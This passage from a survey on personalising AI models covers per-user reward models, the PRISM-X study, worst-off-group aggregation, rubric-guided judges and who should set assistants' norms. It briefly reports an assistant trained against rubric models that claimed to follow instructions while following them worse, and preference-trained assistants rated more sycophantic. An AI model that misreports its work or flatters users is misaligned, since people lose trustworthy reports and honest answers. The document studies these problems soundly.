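Park and colleagues also describe a version that sorts people into clusters, placing each person in the one whose reward model best predicts their choices. More clusters fit individuals better but leave fewer judgements to train each reward model. Someone who is like neither Ana nor Ben still ends up in one of the clusters.

### Tests with real people

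Kirk and colleagues note that researchers usually test personalised methods, including Poddar and colleagues', on simulated users. Their own experiment, PRISM-X, used real people. Its personalised assistant learned a short code for each participant, which was placed before the prompt like a hidden description, and a generic code for people without a history.

After longer conversations, participants rated the personalised assistant 5.78 points higher than the ordinary one on a 100-point scale. They rated the assistant trained on everyone's pooled judgements 4.33 points higher than the ordinary one, so three quarters of the gain didn't depend on knowing the individual. Compared with the ordinary assistant, participants said they would pay 43 cents more a week for the personalised one and 33 cents more for the pooled one. Describing the person in the prompt instead lowered ratings by 3.61 points,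 largely because the answers became shorter.

The individual data added something, because the personalised assistant kept more of its advantage than the pooled one after Kirk and colleagues allowed for length. The small difference could mean that people want much the same things from an assistant, or that so few comparisons per person reveal little about individual tastes.

A pooled reward model is also fairly hard to improve on. *PEBS* (2026) reports one with 7 billion parameters that was trained on judgements from 1,113 PRISM participants and correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices made by 278 others. A personal reward model has to do better than this to justify collecting judgements from every user.

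### Training for the worst-off group

A developer with a reward for each group can still train one assistant for everyone. Park and colleagues combine the rewards of N people or groups with

$$\text{Agg}_{\alpha}(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

As α approaches 0, the combined reward becomes the average. As α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward, so training serves whoever is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues built a training method around this egalitarian aim in 2024.

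Suppose answer A gives two equal groups rewards of 3 and 1, and answer B gives both 1.8. A has the higher average, but B scores higher when α is below about −0.4. The developer has to choose α, and preference data can't determine how much average benefit to give up for the worst-off group.

Comparisons also don't show who is worst off, because they reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose including the Pell Grant information is worth 10 more to low-income students than leaving it out, and 1 less to richer ones. If leaving it out scores 0 for both groups, the lowest reward is −1 with the information and 0 without it, so a model trained to raise the lowest reward would leave it out. If including it scores 0 for low-income students instead, leaving it out scores −10 for them, and the model would include it. Both scales predict the same choices from each group. Ranking answers by average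 reward avoids this problem, because moving a group's zero changes every answer's average by the same amount.

Training a model to maximize the lowest reward across groups can give a tiny group a veto, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' cautious scoring can. That may be right for harm, but in matters of taste it could leave everyone with the answer that the most easily displeased group dislikes least.

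### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also write the standard down and have a language model apply it. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), one model writes a rubric for the prompt, and another uses it to decide which response is better. ReVeR scores each response separately, and its judge can write and run a short program. If a prompt asks for a vivid product description of at most 100 words, the program counts the words and the judge reads the text to decide whether it is vivid.

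Training with rubrics can still depend on preference data. To train ReVeR, Liu and Wang started from 41,388 existing comparisons. A stronger model wrote a rubric from each prompt alone and scored the two responses without knowing which one the label favoured. Liu and Wang kept the 73.2% of cases in which the preferred response scored higher. The labels therefore determined which rubrics ReVeR learned from, but didn't change the rubrics themselves.

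Recent tests compare rubric-guided judges with other reward models. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts rubrics from preference data and gives them to an 8-billion-parameter judge without further training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training the rubric writer and the judge, then tests them on kinds of writing absent from their training data. *Open Rubric System* (2026) includes a test based on users' subjective preferences in open-ended chat.

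| Test | Rubric-guided judge | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 80.9% | 78.2% (Skywork, 8 billion parameters) |
| RM-Bench, another benchmark | 88.3% | 82.6% (the same Skywork model) |
| Unfamiliar kinds of writing | 63.2% | 59.8% (RM-R1, 7 billion parameters) |
| Users' subjective preferences | 73.5% | 79.6% (another Skywork model, 8 billion parameters) |

The Skywork models learned their scores directly from comparisons, while RM-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a judgement. Rubric-guided judges such as RM-R1 did better on the benchmarks and on unfamiliar writing, but worse at predicting what users like. One explanation is that a rubric captures requirements well but misses preferences that people don't put into words, though the systems differ in too many other ways for these results to prove it.

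Over-optimisation also affects written criteria, so higher accuracy can come with a worse rubric. When Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer further to predict people's choices, accuracy rose but the rubrics agreed less with those written by experts. They also trained assistants against competing rubric models that compare two responses. The most accurate of these rubric models produced an assistant that claimed to have followed its instructions but followed them less well than before training.

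### The text still needs interpreting

A written rule covers cases that nobody has judged, but how it applies to them depends on how the judge model interprets its words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that a court judge consulted about the legal meaning of "landscaping". When asked whether installing a trampoline counts, the model gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others.

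*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tested how consistently different language models apply the same principles to pairs of responses. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time across repeated runs. So some of the disagreement between models is random, but some arises because they interpret the principles differently. A developer who replaces the judge model may therefore change the standard even if the written principles stay the same.

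Broad rules leave the most room for differing interpretations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found cases in which narrow and broad readings of a rule led to opposite verdicts. One of the rules that judge models disagreed on most requires the assistant to minimise assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support. Mentioning the Pell Grant to every applicant is fine on a narrow reading of this rule, but on a broad reading it may count as assuming that the applicant is poor.

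Longer sets of rules also lead to inconsistent verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judge models reach different verdicts when they apply all the rules together than when they apply them one by one. Prompting, training and rewriting the rules reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes adding human decisions on varied cases, much as courts use precedent. The judge model would then have better guidance, but it would again have to extend a limited set of human judgements to new cases, and people may decide those cases differently.

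### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two answers is usually judging how well each one meets a standard, not saying which they would enjoy. Their choice is evidence about that standard, much as a driving examiner's marks are evidence about what counts as good driving.

Preferences also change with experience, adapt to what is available, and sometimes involve hurting other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want a general assistant to meet the ideal of a good assistant. It would admit when it doesn't know what someone wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refuse to harm others. It would still learn each user's preferences to help them, but those preferences wouldn't define good help.

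Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy an assistant that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes. Averaging their answers would be a fair way to measure enjoyment but a poor way to decide whether the assistant should generate the stories, because the question ignores the copyright holders' claim. They suggest that people with such claims could have a veto.

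If annotators are judging harm against a standard, there is less reason to give everyone's judgement equal weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a harm would affect most, who often know more about it. They also object to pooling judgements made for different purposes. PRISM participants rated answers by their own standards, while Anthropic's annotators judged them for helpfulness or harm, so combining the two sets of judgements mixes answers to different questions.

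### Who sets the standards?

Someone also has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise calls for fair deliberation. But *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that people disagree both about which norms are right and about how to settle the question. Whoever chooses an AI's norms may therefore gain illegitimate authority over others. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that any decision about a shared system creates winners and losers, so institutions that can resolve the conflict matter most.

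Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that negotiations may fail. They reply that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes, and that developers could use rules people would agree to if they negotiated. The second suggestion brings back the problem of predicting that hypothetical agreement from what real people have said. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a related test from social contract theory, which is whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, but people can also disagree about what is reasonable.

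Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry instead that a fair procedure may simply endorse bad values if the people negotiating hold them. They propose a fixed minimum standard for every assistant, with competence as the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how to pursue it. Under this standard, an assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial. It also could not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to a patient, even if doing so would make the patient more likely to take it.

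Ranking the principles in a fixed order settles some conflicts in advance, but not all. If the law requires an assistant to leave something out, Kazeev and Phan accept the omission but want the developer to disclose it. They also concede that how strictly an assistant can apply the honesty rule depends on what users and institutions will tolerate. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that someone must use discretion when principles conflict. Written principles improve on raw preferences mainly by making the question clearer and letting critics see the choices.

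### What to personalise and what to share

Personal rewards preserve differences that any single score would override. Ana can get her list, Ben can get his reassurance, and low-income students can hear about the Pell Grant without anyone else having to read about it. But the assistant has to know who they are, and for someone with no history, it falls back on what it learned from everyone. PRISM-X participants rated methods that ask people for their preferences at 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer them from sources such as chat history or psychological traits at 52.5.

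Personalisation can also reward flattery. On a ten-point scale, the two PRISM-X assistants trained on preferences scored 0.50 higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. Participants liked both traits. Holding length and the other measured traits constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. One of the two assistants was trained on pooled preferences, so personalisation isn't the only cause. But a personal reward model could learn which kind of flattery works on one person.

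If personal rewards also cover facts, they could divide people. Two neighbours who ask whether a vaccine is safe can reasonably get answers that differ in length and tone, but they should get the same facts. Kazeev and Phan make much the same distinction between adapting the presentation and changing the answer.

What a user wants may harm other people. Kazeev and Phan warn that where bribery is routine, an assistant fitted to local preferences would come under pressure to help users arrange bribes. The people harmed may never use the assistant, so their objections don't appear in anyone's personal reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people lose little by each having their own version of an assistant if its behaviour has little effect on others, but that they need common rules if it does others serious harm.

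By this test, length, format, tone and many choices about how to live can vary from user to user. Requests for bank robbery instructions, fabricated evidence or help harassing a tenant need the same answer for everyone. Any exception also weakens a limit on dangerous help, since a robber needs only one permissive assistant. Factual accuracy should also be a shared rule, because users act on what they are told in ways that affect others.

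A developer could build this in by letting the personal score choose only among answers that pass a shared limit:

$$\max_{y}\; r_i(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x,y) \ge c$$

Here h is a common safety score and c is the lowest value allowed. Unlike in a weighted sum, even a very strong personal preference cannot make up for a safety score below c. The developer still has to obtain h from human judgements or from a model's reading of written rules, and set c for people who disagree about where the limit should be.
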